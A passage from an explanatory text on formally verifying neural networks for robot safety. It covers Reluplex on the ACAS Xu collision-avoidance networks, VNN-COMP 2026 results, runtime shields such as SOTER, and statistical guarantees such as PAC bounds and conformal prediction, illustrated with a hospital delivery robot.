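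One remedy is to split the interval. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases together prove the requirement. But a network with 300 ReLUs may need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The other remedy is to bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and y is at most 1, so no splitting is needed. The best current verifiers calculate such lines on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose.

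### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu system advises pilotless aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft. These inputs have exact meanings, so engineers could write requirements for the networks without having to define which patterns of pixels count as an aircraft.

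Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then tries to correct them. It splits the ReLU into two cases only if repeated corrections fail. In 2017 it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

The team tested ten properties. The first was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower (a low score means good advice). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, it found an input on which one network's advice differed from the original table. The team said retraining would fix this.

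A third result concerned the team's requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. So even with five well-defined inputs, the first version of the requirement was wrong for most of the networks.

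Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. If the variables are 0 or 1, "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The problem is still decidable, because such a network has no loops and always finishes after a fixed number of steps.

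### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, and the tools generally had at most six hours for each group. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, although some of these questions had originally taken days to settle.

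A few of the groups show what the winner could and couldn't do:

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools had to settle | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whether the certificate is valid in every state | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the turning advice is acceptable | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether tiny pixel changes alter the label | 123 of 200 |
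| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Whether pixel changes alter the label | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Whether a tiny camera movement alters the label | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changes to one or more pixels alter the label | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of the questions about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but hardly any of those questions have known counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly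 reports a proof. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers outside this set.

The questions about indoor robots, which seem closest to a hospital's needs, cover very small movements. In a typical case, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The delivery robot covers that distance in ten microseconds. It travels 10 centimetres between commands, so its designers would need about 5,000 such proofs in a row to cover that distance, for one view of one corridor in which nothing else moves.

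Learned controllers with only a few inputs are more promising. The safety certificates in the table cover every state of the controlled system within fixed limits, rather than the neighbourhood of one example. The winner also settled all 80 questions about the stability of a learned controller for a simplified drone. But the drone's motion was modelled by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the assumptions φ have to include that this approximation is close enough.

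A second network can supply images to make up for the missing definition of a pedestrian or a car. In another group of questions, a trained generator produces camera images of a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to show that another network estimates the distance correctly for all of them. The winner settled 20 of these 21 questions and found counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so the generator is now part of the world model.

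Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, which recognises ten kinds of object in small photographs, was trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 84% of the pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% robust. A network with the same design, trained to tolerate 8 levels, classified only 57% correctly, and a verifier could prove 35% robust.

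Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Two researchers built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. A hospital that relied on Vibecheck would still be trusting a program that an AI wrote. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs of their positive results, which a small checker could then test.

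### Models with billions of parameters

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. The programme of a January 2026 VNN-COMP event mentions these models as a reason verification matters for robotics.

Robot foundation models are far larger than the networks that verifiers handle. Physical Intelligence's π0, from late 2024, has about 3.3 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from 2025, has about 2.2 billion. Figure's Helix, also from 2025, combines a model of 7 billion parameters with a faster one of 80 million. π0 is about 24 times the size of VGG-16. The small transformers in the verification competition are a fairer comparison, because these robot models are also built on transformers, and π0 is more than 40,000 times their size.

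A much faster verifier would still leave two problems. First, the robot runs its model repeatedly, and each movement changes the next picture, so a proof about a whole task needs a model of how the ward looks from every position the robot might reach. Second, the requirement is hard to state formally. A robot told to put a cup of tea on a tray has succeeded if the cup is upright on the tray and nobody has scalded their hand, but neither condition is defined in terms of pixels.

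### A shield around the network

Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and put a shield between it and the motors. Like the ModelPlex monitor or the gatekeeper that requires proofs, a shield replaces any command it can't verify as safe with one from a simpler fallback controller. The proof covers only the shield and the fallback controller, so the network can have billions of parameters.

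In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues tested a system of this kind, SOTER, on a simulated drone that flew between points in a city. The drone had a fast controller that nobody had verified and a slower one that kept it clear of obstacles. It worked like this:

1. The fast controller flies the drone.
2. At regular intervals, the shield works out whether the drone could leave the safe region before the shield can next intervene, whatever the fast controller does.
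3. If it could, the slow controller takes over.
4. Once the drone is well inside the safe region again, the fast controller gets control back.

With the fast controller, the drone flew a short circuit in about 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The slow controller took about 24 seconds. With the shield, the drone stayed safe and took about 14 seconds, about 40% longer than with the fast controller alone.

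The team then ran the shielded drone for 104 simulated hours. The fast controller flew it more than 96% of the time. The shield switched to a safe controller and avoided a likely failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the shield's decision was correct, but the computer's operating system didn't run the safe controller soon enough. The proof had assumed the safe controller would run on time, and the team suggested using an operating system designed for strict deadlines.

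The fast controller in the circuit test was conventional, though the shield would have worked the same way with a learned one. In 2022, Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on a four-legged robot that was learning new gaits. When the robot came close to falling, a conventional controller took over until a simplified model of the robot's body predicted that the next movements would be safe. In simulation, the robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with the other methods the team tested, and it learned its tasks about as well or better. The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes.

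A shield doesn't always reduce performance, since a robot that falls less often can spend more time learning. But Yang and colleagues had no proof that their fallback could always keep the robot from falling, and sometimes it couldn't. A proof is much harder for a walking robot than for one on wheels, because braking doesn't bring a falling robot to a safe state.

### Why the shield still has to see

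The delivery robot's shield depends on a measurement of the distance to the nearest person. If a learned camera network supplies it, φ has to include a limit on the network's errors. For example, if the network is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, the shield can require a reading of 3.15 metres instead of 2.75 before it permits full speed. But no margin helps if the network fails to detect a patient lying on the floor and reports an empty corridor.

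A laser scanner avoids part of the problem because it measures the distance to a surface without recognising the object. The shield can then require that the moving robot touch nothing. This works for a robot that carries medicine along corridors, although a scanner at ankle height may miss a tabletop. An arm that hands out cups can't meet this requirement because it has to touch people. Its shield can limit the force of any contact, but the shield needs perception to distinguish a patient's hand from her eye and to identify which patient should get the cup.

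A runtime monitor that compares the camera with the scanner can't detect a patient whom both miss. *Science of Safe AI* describes this limit as the lack of ground truth while the system is running.

### Guarantees from samples

Engineers can also estimate how often a network is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot completes 3,000 deliveries without a collision. If its true collision rate were 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the chance of this record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Guarantees of this form are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence and "approximately" to the collision rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

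The method needs no access to the network's parameters, so it works for a model of any size. But small rates take a very long time to establish. Showing with the same confidence that collisions happen less than once in a million deliveries would take about 3 million deliveries without a collision, or more than 160 years at 50 deliveries a day.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method, puts a margin of error around each answer. To apply it to the camera network, engineers could proceed as follows:

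1. Take 99 pictures from the hospital and measure the true distance to the person in each.
2. Calculate the network's error for every picture and sort the errors by size.
3. Use the 95th smallest error, say 0.4 metres, as the margin for new pictures.

If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds however the network works. According to Ladner and colleagues, a verifier called NNV uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but its results are then only probabilistic.

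A 95% guarantee is too weak for a shield. The robot takes ten readings a second, so on average one reading every two seconds could fall outside the margin, although only overestimates of the distance are dangerous. A 99.9999% guarantee needs at least 999,999 measured pictures. The percentage is also an average over everybody the robot meets. If 5% of people in the corridors use wheelchairs, the overall figure could still be 95% when the margin holds for 97% of readings of other people but only 60% of readings of wheelchair users.

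The guarantees differ most when conditions change, for example when the hospital installs dimmer lights:

| Guarantee | What it promises | After the lights change |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of local robustness | The label stays the same for every picture within a stated distance of one example | Still true, but the new pictures may all lie outside that distance |
| Proof about a shield | The robot meets ψ whenever φ holds | Still true, but φ may fail if the sensor's errors grow |
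| PAC bound | The failure rate is below a stated figure, with stated confidence | No promise until the engineers test again |
| Conformal prediction | The margin contains the true value with at least the stated probability | The probability may fall to any level |

Some newer versions of conformal prediction widen the margin after errors, so that the long-run average error rate recovers. These methods need the true distance soon after each prediction, and a robot in a corridor often can't get it.

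The proof about the shield has a practical advantage here, because φ lists what has to remain true. An engineer can use a tape measure in the dimmer corridor to check whether the distance readings are still accurate to within 0.4 metres. The statistical guarantees assume that the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones, which covers the lights, the patients' clothes, the time of day and anything else that affects a picture. That is much harder to test.

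Similarly, when the manufacturer installs a new version of the network, the 3,000 clean deliveries are no longer direct evidence about the robot's driving, and the count has to start again. The shield's proof remains valid unless the new network also supplies the distances.
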